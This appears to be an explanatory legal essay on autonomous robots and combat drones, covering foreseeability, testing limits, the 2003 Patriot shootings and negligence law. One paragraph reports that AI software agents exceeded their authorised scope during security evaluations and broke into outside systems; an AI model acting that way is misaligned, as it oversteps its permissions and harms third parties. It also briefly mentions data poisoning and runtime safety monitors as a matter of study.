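# Unpredictable autonomous robots and the law: loss of control, fault and the regulation of combat robots

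## What does it mean for a robot to be unpredictable or out of control, and why does the law care?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a human deciding each one. Self-driving cars, some delivery carts and some weapons are examples. A combat robot is an armed robot that identifies, selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has activated it. Diplomats call these machines autonomous weapon systems, while newspapers tend to call them "killer robots".

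Much of the law on dangerous conduct depends on what a person could foresee and control. A driver who hits a cyclist has to pay if a careful driver would have seen the danger and braked. A gunner who shells a market commits a war crime if he means to hit the shoppers. An autonomous robot makes some choices itself, so a person blamed for the harm it causes may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted what it would do or stopped it in time. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warned that if courts accept that nobody could have foreseen what a learning machine did, its victims may have no way to obtain compensation. For the same reason, a death caused by an autonomous weapon might go unpunished. Governments have discussed that prospect for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026, as Anews reported,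 they agreed to keep talking for two more years without committing to binding rules.

### Autonomy is a matter of degree

Scherer uses "autonomous machines" for machines that act without direct human instruction, on information that they gather and analyse themselves. Read literally, this definition includes a thermostat, so we learn little from calling a machine autonomous. It helps to ask which decisions a person has handed over, such as the route, the speed or the choice of target. It also matters whether the machine runs for a second or a day before anyone checks it, and whether it operates in an empty field or a crowded street. Some machines also change their behaviour with experience. A gun that shoots down missiles has a great deal of autonomy in choosing its targets, which it does in moments, but it may be bolted to a ship's deck beside an operator who can cancel the shot.

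Words such as "choose" and "learn" describe mechanisms here. Scherer defines a learning system as one that collects new data and uses it to change how it acts, and he says he does not mean to imply that it is conscious.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the rules that limit how armed conflict is fought. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines it as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors measure heat, light, shape, movement or sound. Software or a simple trigger compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as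 the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the governments' expert group under the CCW, adds the verb "identify", requiring that a system be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target. A pressure mine doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense, so the added verb could affect whether the definition covers the simplest weapons.

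A drone is not a combat robot under the ICRC definition if it is autonomous only in other functions, such as navigating or locking on to a target that a person has already picked.

### Combat robots in use

The oldest autonomous weapons are defensive. Close-in weapon systems are rapid-firing guns that destroy missiles just before they reach a ship, and active protection systems protect tanks in a similar way. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, since armies have scattered them with far less restraint. Some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until a target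 appears and then dive into it, are also autonomous weapons, but they are used for attack rather than defence.

The war in Ukraine has put the most pressure on these habits, largely because both sides jam radio links, and a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is harder to stop. Reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test of one that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot steered it by hand, selected a car on his video screen and let go of the stick after a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. An onboard computer flies this model for up to the last 500 metres. Because the pilot picked the car, the drone is not a combat robot in the ICRC's sense, even though he then stopped steering it.

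Russia fielded a drone called the V2U in early 2025. According to *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 survey by the weapons specialist McAuliffe, it can select and attack targets on its own after launch. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer in recovered examples, and the variants of late 2025 carried no communications hardware, so no operator could have steered them. McAuliffe also describes a Russian strike in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station. Operators had chosen the general area, and software chose the final strike point. She classes this as partial autonomy, but if the software picked the object to hit, rather than only refining its aim at an object a person had chosen, the strike meets the ICRC definition in full. On the Ukrainian side, a former defence minister has claimed that a drone selected targets in Crimea without any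 link to a pilot.

This evidence calls for caution because much of it comes from manufacturers, ministers and analysts on one side of the war. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a given attack. McAuliffe reckons that drones with any such AI guidance make up a small share of the millions that the two armies have launched. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

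### Two invented cases

Real incidents come with disputed facts, so two invented ones will carry the legal questions.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot to a pharmacy, which uses it to carry parcels along city pavements. The robot keeps learning after the sale, adjusting its routes according to how long each trip takes, and the manufacturer advertises this as a strength. After some months it finds a shortcut through a service alley that no tester ever saw it use. Coming out of the alley, it runs into a pedestrian and breaks her hip. A clerk at the pharmacy could have stopped it from a screen, but nobody was watching that trip. Nothing in the robot had broken, and nobody had tampered with it.

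A commander expects enemy armour to cross a stretch of countryside. She releases an armed drone for two hours over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area to attack armoured vehicles. She cannot see through its camera or call it back. The drone's target profile is based on the shape and heat of such vehicles, and it performed well in trials. During the second hour, the drone destroys a farm tractor and kills the farmer driving it.

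The commander's weapon killed a civilian even though she had cautiously chosen a purely military target. Tanks and other purely military objects are much easier to tell apart from civilian ones, and they do not lose their military character from one hour to the next. By contrast, the ICRC warns that a weapon set to hit converted utility trucks runs a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

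### Predictability, foreseeability and control

People run these three ideas together, and the legal argument depends on keeping them apart.

Predictability is a technical quality, a matter of how well people can say in advance what a machine will do in given conditions, and it comes in degrees. Suppose trials show that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one once in a thousand encounters. Engineers can then forecast the number of errors over many flights quite well, but not which vehicles the drone will misidentify. The forecast also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Reliability is a different quality, since a stopped clock is predictable but not reliable. Both terms have started to appear in legal drafting. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep a clause requiring a weapon's functions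 for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

A robot's unpredictable act may still cause an injury that the law treats as foreseeable. The legal test is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated this kind of harm, which a judge or jury decides. Suppose a delivery robot takes an alley that nobody predicted it would take and hits a pedestrian. A court could still find that any sensible manufacturer would expect a heavy machine on a pavement to hit somebody sooner or later. Much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm.

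Designers may even want a system to surprise them. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour predicted the patient's prospects better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to medical thinking at the time. People build such systems to find answers they would have missed. So a manufacturer can honestly say that it did not foresee the alley, and its customer can reply that finding unforeseen routes was the selling point.

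Control is the human ability to direct a machine or stop it. Being able to predict a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. A chess program plays moves that surprise its programmers, but it does nothing except play chess and anyone can switch it off. A buried mine behaves the same way every time, but the soldier who laid it cannot control who steps on it.

Scherer divides loss of control by asking who can still intervene. Loss of *local* control means that the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, though others might. Loss of *general* control means that no human can. If a thief takes over the delivery robot by breaking into its software, the pharmacy has lost local control, and general control survives in the thief's hands. Scherer gives four ways in which control may slip:

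- A malfunction, such as a corrupted file or a damaged sensor.
- A security breach.
- The speed of computers compared with people. His illustration is automated share trading, where programs act in nanoseconds and nobody can step in; the "flash crash" of 2010 came from such programs interacting.
- Flawed programming. This interests him most, because a deliberate design decision can directly cause a loss of control that nobody intended.

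If the machine can also learn and adapt, he adds, people may find it hard to regain control once they have lost it.

Scherer treats the loss of general control as much the graver risk, but he notes that it need not endanger the public as long as the machine's objectives match the public's, which he thinks is hard to ensure. The harm also depends on what the machine can do. Taken literally, his definition covers a V2U with no radio from the moment of launch, since no human can steer it or call it back, but one drone with one warhead and a limited range can do only limited damage. Large numbers of drones could do much more, and McAuliffe thinks it plausible that thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate at once within a few years.

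"Loss" is an odd word for either invented case. The pharmacy could have stopped its robot but was not watching it. The commander gave up control on purpose when she released the drone, because she valued a weapon that needed no further attention. A legal rule that applies only when control fails would cover neither case.

### Which rules depend on foresight

Three bodies of law apply to these cases. Civil law makes people pay for harm, criminal law punishes them, and the law of war limits what either side may attack. Civil and criminal law vary between countries, so the table gives only what countries' laws have in common. In both, fault means a blameworthy state of mind or a failure of care.

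| Rule | What it requires | Does it depend on foresight? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person pays for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. | Yes. Reasonable care extends only to risks that a reasonable person would anticipate. |
| Strict liability | A person pays for harm from certain activities or products without proof of fault. The victim must still prove what caused the harm. | Much less, though many versions keep some limits. |
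| Criminal intent | The accused aimed at the result or, in many systems, knew that it was practically certain. | Yes, and the accused must actually have had the aim or the knowledge. |
| Recklessness | The accused knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead. | Yes. In most systems the accused must actually have been aware of the risk. |
| Distinction | Attackers direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. | Yes for a combat robot, because its user must judge in advance what will trigger it. |
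| Proportionality | Attackers refrain if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. | Yes, openly. The rule compares two forecasts. |
| Precautions | Attackers take feasible steps to check their targets and to spare civilians. | Yes. Nobody can guard against a danger without some idea of it. |

Foresight means different things in different rows of the table. In a negligence claim, the court considers what risks a reasonable manufacturer would have anticipated, so failing to think of such a risk is no defence. For intent and recklessness, the prosecutor has to prove what the accused was actually thinking. It is therefore much harder to convict a commander who honestly believed that her drone would ignore tractors than to sue a manufacturer successfully.

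The three attack rules also raise a problem of timing. The commander has to apply them when she activates the drone, because no human chooses anything after that, whereas someone who fires at a vehicle in view can judge that particular vehicle. On the ICRC's reading, she must ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole hundred square kilometres and for the full two hours. She must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes, which seem to include a farmer driving out to his field.

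Rules also differ in when they apply. Rules before the event, such as bans, licences, compulsory tests and the weapon review, apply while people can still avoid the harm. In a weapon review, a state checks before use whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Rules after the event apply once somebody has suffered harm, through damages or punishment. A city that refuses to license pavement robots that keep learning after sale is using a rule before the event, while an injured pedestrian who sues relies on a rule after it. The attack rules apply at both stages, because they bind the commander before she releases the drone and a prosecutor could apply them to her later.

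Scherer thinks autonomy most undermines rules that apply after harm occurs, because they depend on foreseeability and control, and he doubts they would work at all against a catastrophic risk. Rules that apply beforehand are difficult in practice, because people can develop AI with little visible infrastructure, in several countries at once, from components that others wrote for other purposes, and outsiders may be unable to see the flaws. He was still fairly hopeful, because large companies that regulators could easily find were doing most of the important work. Drone warfare looks more like the scattered development that worried him, although the armies involved are easy to find. McAuliffe describes Ukrainian firms packaging a chip and a camera into modules that fit many kinds of drone.

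## Why can testing and supervision not remove the uncertainty?

Thorough testing before release and human supervision afterwards both help a great deal, but they cannot remove the uncertainty. A dangerous fault can be so rare that no affordable test would reveal it, yet still kill people once the machine is in wide use. The supervisor may have a minute or less to notice a problem, or may simply trust what the screen shows.

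### Where the surprises come from

The most familiar problem is that tests cannot cover everything a robot may meet in open surroundings. A factory robot in a cage handles the same part in the same place all day, while the pharmacy's delivery robot has to cope with whatever is on the pavement. Its designers will have thought of prams, dogs and wet leaves, but perhaps not of two removal men carrying a mirror that reflects a clear stretch of pavement into the robot's camera. Even when engineers can list the hazards, they cannot try every combination. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms against 22 disturbances, such as a blurred camera or a delayed command, at three strengths each, which makes 66 conditions. Combining any three disturbances, at any mix of strengths, adds another 41,580, and a city street has far more than 22 possible disturbances.

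Software trained on examples is also hard to predict. Training adjusts the internal numbers of a network, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the examples. This does not establish what the network will do with an input unlike any of those examples, but it will still produce an output. Suppose the commander's drone learned to recognise armoured vehicles from thousands of pictures, and the few tractors among them all had their front loaders down. A tractor with its loader raised and its engine hot may resemble the armoured vehicles more than the tractors in the pictures. Engineers cannot discover this by reading the code, because nobody wrote a rule for it.

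In war, the enemy also tries to make the weapon fail. An army that learns that drones look for a tank's outline and heat can put a stove inside a plywood tank, or disguise its real tanks as farm machinery. If the weapon's makers then loosen the target profile to catch the disguised tanks, the weapon is more likely to attack real farm machinery. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list two subtler methods among the hazards in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. These are adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to fool a classifier, and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data. An enemy is more dangerous than chance because he looks for the conditions that the machine handles worst and then repeats them.

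Learning after sale is a problem even without an enemy. By the time the pharmacy's robot found its alley, it was no longer the version that had passed the tests. Blanchard and colleagues note that the ability to learn can improve a weapon's performance and help it adjust to changing conditions, but also makes it harder to predict. The manufacturer could freeze the software so that the robot stayed as it was when tested, but it would then keep making whatever mistakes it started with.

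Robots that behave well alone may behave badly together. For example, two delivery robots from different firms might meet head on. If one gives way to its right and the other to its left, they will face each other again, and they may keep moving sideways until one falls off the kerb into the road. This could happen even if both firms had tested thoroughly, because neither had tested with the other firm's robot.

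Supervision also depends on a radio link, and enemy jamming can cut that link even if the operator planned to supervise the whole flight. Designers must therefore choose in advance whether a drone that loses contact lands, flies home, circles or continues its attack. If it lands, the enemy may capture it. If it flies home, it may lead the enemy to the people who launched it. If it continues its attack, nobody can call it off when a school bus drives into the area.

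A robot's behaviour still has limits because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, hardware and software fix the range of things a machine can do. A pavement robot may surprise its owner in many ways, but it cannot fly. They see a problem with the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, because predictability comes in degrees and someone would have to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be before it is banned.

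### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an army tests the commander's drone by flying it past civilian vehicles, and on each pass the drone has an unknown chance p of wrongfully attacking one. If the passes are independent, the chance of n clean passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Even a bad drone can get through a short test by luck, so statisticians work out how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, which usually means it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean passes is about 3/n.

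Three hundred clean passes therefore support a claim that the drone fails less than once in 100 passes. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 clean passes, and for 1 in a million it needs three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the army needs about 47,000 passes instead of 30,000. If the engineers then repair the fault, the software is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

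The true rate may be far below the bound, but a commander who has only the bound cannot know that. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles, a thousand flights that each pass 50 such vehicles would produce about five wrongful attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and that the conditions of use match those of the test. Both assumptions are easy to break. Flying over the same ten tractors 30,000 times provides far less evidence than 30,000 different encounters. An army can learn rather little from tests over dry fields in spring about how the drone will behave at harvest, when the fields fill with large hot machines, and almost nothing about how it will behave against an enemy who has studied it.

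The best-known figures on the limits of testing come from self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, compared them with human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the cars' actual death rate to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

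Assuming a fleet of 100 made sense in 2016, when Google had 55 such cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, agreed with the conclusion but calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The correction is fair, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has in effect already released them, and the public is taking part in the test.

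Kalra and Paddock's method requires far fewer miles for common harms. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Road testing can therefore show whether a car injures people too often much sooner than whether it kills them too often. Combat robots are harder to test, because no army can collect hundreds of millions of realistic encounters with an enemy in peacetime.

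### Robots that run on large learned models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household and tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, seven models completed between 79% and 97% of 40 tasks in normal conditions. When one of 22 disturbances was added, their average success rates fell to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate.

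A model can also fail abruptly. π0.5, the model with the best overall scores, kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. Someone who tested only mild blur would have judged the two models equally safe.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 models on tasks they had not practised. The models averaged 32.9% on tasks similar in kind to their training data and 7.2% on unfamiliar ones. A model with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO scored 8%. Combinations of disturbances were harder still, and the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three at once. A maker who tests each hazard separately may therefore badly overestimate how well a robot will perform when several occur together, such as rain, a dirty lens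 and moved furniture.

An earlier study, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), reported that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, especially to the camera angle and the robot's starting position. It also found that models barely reacted to changes in wording, apparently because they tended to ignore the instructions. Chen and colleagues tested their own set of seven models and found that two collapsed almost completely when a distracting instruction appeared beside the real one, while the other five held up tolerably. The two findings are compatible, since the models and the tests differ. Steady performance when testers reword instructions does not show that a model is reliable, because a model that ignores its instructions will also perform steadily.

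A success rate also leaves out how a robot fails. An arm that stops short of a cup and one that sweeps the cup onto a child's lap both score zero. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) argues for measuring a robot's behaviour under disturbed inputs as well as its success. That behaviour matters more than the success rate to anyone who has to pay compensation.

These figures do not estimate how often a robot will fail in a real kitchen, because the researchers chose the disturbances and set their strength, and nearly all the tests ran in simulation. The robots were also mechanical arms, not weapons. Evidence from physical machines is thinner. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which tested real two-armed robots, cites earlier work with performance drops of 20% to 70% on new objects, layouts or viewpoints, and notes that the leading evaluations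 often used a single arm in simulation. The tests do show that a high score in familiar conditions is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

Testing can also improve a model. When Xiao and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the weaknesses they had found, its score on unfamiliar scenarios rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness to one chosen combination of disturbances rose by 31.8. Retraining on single disturbances gained only 10.9. The improvement was large for a modest amount of extra training, but it applies to the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

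### Simulation, proof and safety monitors

Engineers have three main ways of getting beyond physical trials, and each guarantees something narrower than people tend to hope.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials possible. Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 simulated attempts across their seven models, and suites such as *Colosseum V2* (2026), with 28 tasks and 19 kinds of disturbance, make it easy to run more. If a single system got through 93,800 independent attempts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 31,000. But that bound would apply only to the simulator, which includes mud, scratched lenses and startled pedestrians only if a programmer added them. Simulation is very good at finding faults but provides much weaker evidence that none remain.

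Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody tried. It works well on small, conventional programs. For example, an engineer can prove that a braking program always sends the stop command when the distance sensor reads less than a metre. The proof doesn't cover sensor errors, so the robot can still hit a pedestrian half a metre away if the sensor reads three metres. With learned networks, the provable claims are usually local, for example that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter the label on one particular photograph, and the computation required rises steeply as networks grow. A more basic problem is that nobody can prove that a drone never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one without first defining a civilian vehicle in terms of pixels and heat readings.

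A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the robot as it operates and overrides it when it crosses a limit. It is usually much simpler than the software it checks, so engineers can often verify it properly. Blanchard and colleagues mention geographical boundaries, limits on operating time and remote shutdown as ways to reduce the risk of autonomous weapons. A monitor can also hold a delivery robot to walking pace whatever the learned part of its software outputs, which would have made the collision at the alley less severe. But a monitor needs a safe state to fall back on, and a robot on a pavement can stop more safely than a munition in a dive. It also needs working sensors, and a boundary that relies on satellite navigation is only as reliable as the signal. In the commander's case, a perfect monitor would have kept the drone inside its hundred square kilometres and ended the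 flight after two hours, but the farmer was inside both limits.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that software agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security evaluations and broken into outside organisations' computer systems. These cases are relevant to how hard it is to confine capable software, but they provide little evidence about robots that move through streets or fields, because the agents were programs working over networks.

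### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar follows objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a control station can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. People launched the missiles in both cases, so no combat robot in the ICRC's sense was involved, but the shootings are the best-documented example of what happens when people supervise a largely automatic weapon.

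The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the aircraft's flight path as the pilot began his descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they were based on many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq had. The battery sent a radio query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the pilot and navigator.

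The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine acted alone. The inquiry thought a crew with better information would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly.

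*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American investigators' conclusion that the failed transponder led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, from crew training to the planning of air routes, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful, since a broken transponder is an ordinary event and was fatal only because the other safeguards were also weak.

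On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everybody else more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. But both batteries used the same kind of system and were tracking the same aircraft, so the second report was much weaker confirmation than it must have seemed. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a faster missile.

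The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war and judged that eight of its nine engagements against Iraqi ballistic missiles succeeded and the ninth probably did. It blamed the shootings on poor identification equipment, weak data links between air defence systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks. But crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 allied flights.

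When almost all aircraft in the sky are friendly, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of wrongful attacks. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If the number was two million, two fatal mistakes come to one in a million. Demonstrating a rate that low would have taken about three million trials without an error. Yet Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The same two mistakes made up 18% of them.

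### Why the person watching may not help

The most obvious reason is that a supervisor may have too little time to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in under 17 seconds, and a person may use up most of that noticing it, understanding it and deciding what to do. Waiting for more information can also be dangerous. The Tornado inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

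People tend to agree with the machine even when they have time to think. Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Hawley describes how operators with this bias stop monitoring properly and then do what the system recommends, as the Patriot crews had learned to do. The organisation's culture, in words Hawley quotes, was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of drills in fixed routines, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

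Much of the blame lay with earlier failures. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this in later versions. The information also never properly reached the people who trained the crews, so it was of little use to the soldiers at the screens. As engineers added automation over 25 years, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, while training and procedures stayed much the same. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged everybody to leave things as they were.

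The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley wanted soldiers to actually make the firing decisions, not just formally, and he thought this required crews with much more expertise. These proposals are sensible, but a more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice at catching errors and more reason to trust it. An operator who has seen 999 correct classifications has good grounds for accepting the next one. The pharmacy's clerk had probably gone months without needing to stop the robot.

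### When a machine is more predictable than a person

People are unpredictable too, and defenders of automation can fairly object that critics compare robots with an ideal human. Kalra and Paddock cite official figures in which more than 90% of American crashes are attributed to human error. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A machine is never drunk or tired. A program that does not change after release responds the same way to the same input, so engineers can replay a failure, fix it and install the fix on every copy. They cannot do that with drivers or gunners, although identical copies also share any remaining mistakes.

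Soldiers misidentify aircraft even when computers play little part. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. According to Task & Purpose, its crew had mistaken jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's inquiry, summarised in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) called it a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during active combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at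 least one piloted fighter was responsible, though investigators had not yet established the cause.

These cases undermine the assumption that a person at the trigger makes the outcome predictable, but they don't settle the comparison between people and automatic systems. The Gettysburg's crew was also working with complicated and partly broken equipment, so nobody can say how a sound automatic system would have done in its place. The Kuwaiti evidence was preliminary.

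The case for relying on a machine is strongest when its job is narrow, its software is fixed and its surroundings closely resemble the test conditions. A warship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading straight for the ship, far from any airport, may well be more predictable than a tired gunner. The commander's drone also has a narrow job, but it searches for targets across a hundred square kilometres of other people's farmland. The pharmacy's robot keeps changing its routes. For both the drone and the robot, an engineer could report how the machine performed in trials, but could only guess how closely the trials still matched conditions in the field or the alley.

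## Can someone be negligent for harm that nobody predicted?

Someone can usually be negligent for harm that nobody predicted. In American negligence law, a careless company can owe compensation for such harm, provided it came from the kind of accident a reasonable company would have guarded against. The dispute is over how closely the actual accident must resemble the one a reasonable company would have had in mind. The answer can decide the case when a machine learns its own routes.

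Suppose the pedestrian whom the pharmacy's robot knocked down sues the robot's manufacturer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a study of how American courts should treat injuries by AI agents, lists five things she has to prove. The manufacturer owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach was a factual cause of her injury, it was also a "proximate" cause (close enough for the law to count), and she was hurt, which her broken hip shows. Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause, and the manufacturer wins if it defeats her claim on any one of these three.

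### The pedestrian's claim, step by step

A judge decides whether the manufacturer owed the injured person a duty. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard dislodged a package of fireworks and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to everyone, and that a jury should decide later in the case whether the harm was too remote.

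American states still disagree about whether a duty of care depends on foreseeability. According to Abungu, Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and Oregon courts in effect presume it. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, including how the risk arose.

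In Oregon, the pedestrian would easily pass this stage. In New York, the manufacturer could ask the judge to end the case before a jury heard it, arguing that no reasonable maker would have expected a robot to come out of that alley. This argument ought to fail, because a pedestrian is the most obvious person for a pavement robot to hit. But a judge who thought mainly about the alley might accept it. Kentucky's courts gave up such detailed inquiry largely because judges were using it to dismiss too many claims.

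The jury decides whether there was a breach by considering how likely an injury was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Suppose that programming the robot to stop at every alley mouth would cost $20 per robot per year in slower deliveries. If one robot in 2,000 hits somebody there each year, and the average injury costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50 per robot per year. That is more than $20, so leaving out the stop would be negligent.

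That probability covers every way the robot might hit someone at an alley mouth, so the manufacturer can be negligent without having foreseen the shortcut. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

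Jurors have to use the probability that a reasonable manufacturer would have estimated before the accident, and courts warn them against hindsight. If the manufacturer had good grounds to think that one robot in 100,000 would hit somebody, the expected loss was only $1 per robot, and the manufacturer could reasonably have left out the stop. Whether it had good grounds depends on its testing, and a few hundred clean runs would be far too few to support that estimate.

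Abungu reports that Benhamou and Ferland, two writers on AI liability, argue that nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might cause harm, so nobody can know which precautions would be enough. This is a fair point about precautions aimed at particular faults, but it is much weaker for a walking-pace speed limit or a fixed list of approved streets, because these reduce the danger whatever the robot has learned. A sensible lawyer would base the pedestrian's case on precautions like these.

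Factual cause does not depend on foresight. The pedestrian has to show that she would probably have escaped injury if the manufacturer had been careful. But her claim can still fail if nobody can explain why the robot acted as it did. If she blames the training data, she must show that different data would have kept the robot out of the alley, and Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, doubts that even the makers of a self-driving car could say exactly why it hit somebody. If she instead blames the manufacturer for not making the robot stop at the alley mouth, she needs to show only that a robot that stopped there would not have hit her. American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the evidence hard to get, and she could ask for that if the manufacturer had kept no record of what its robots learned.

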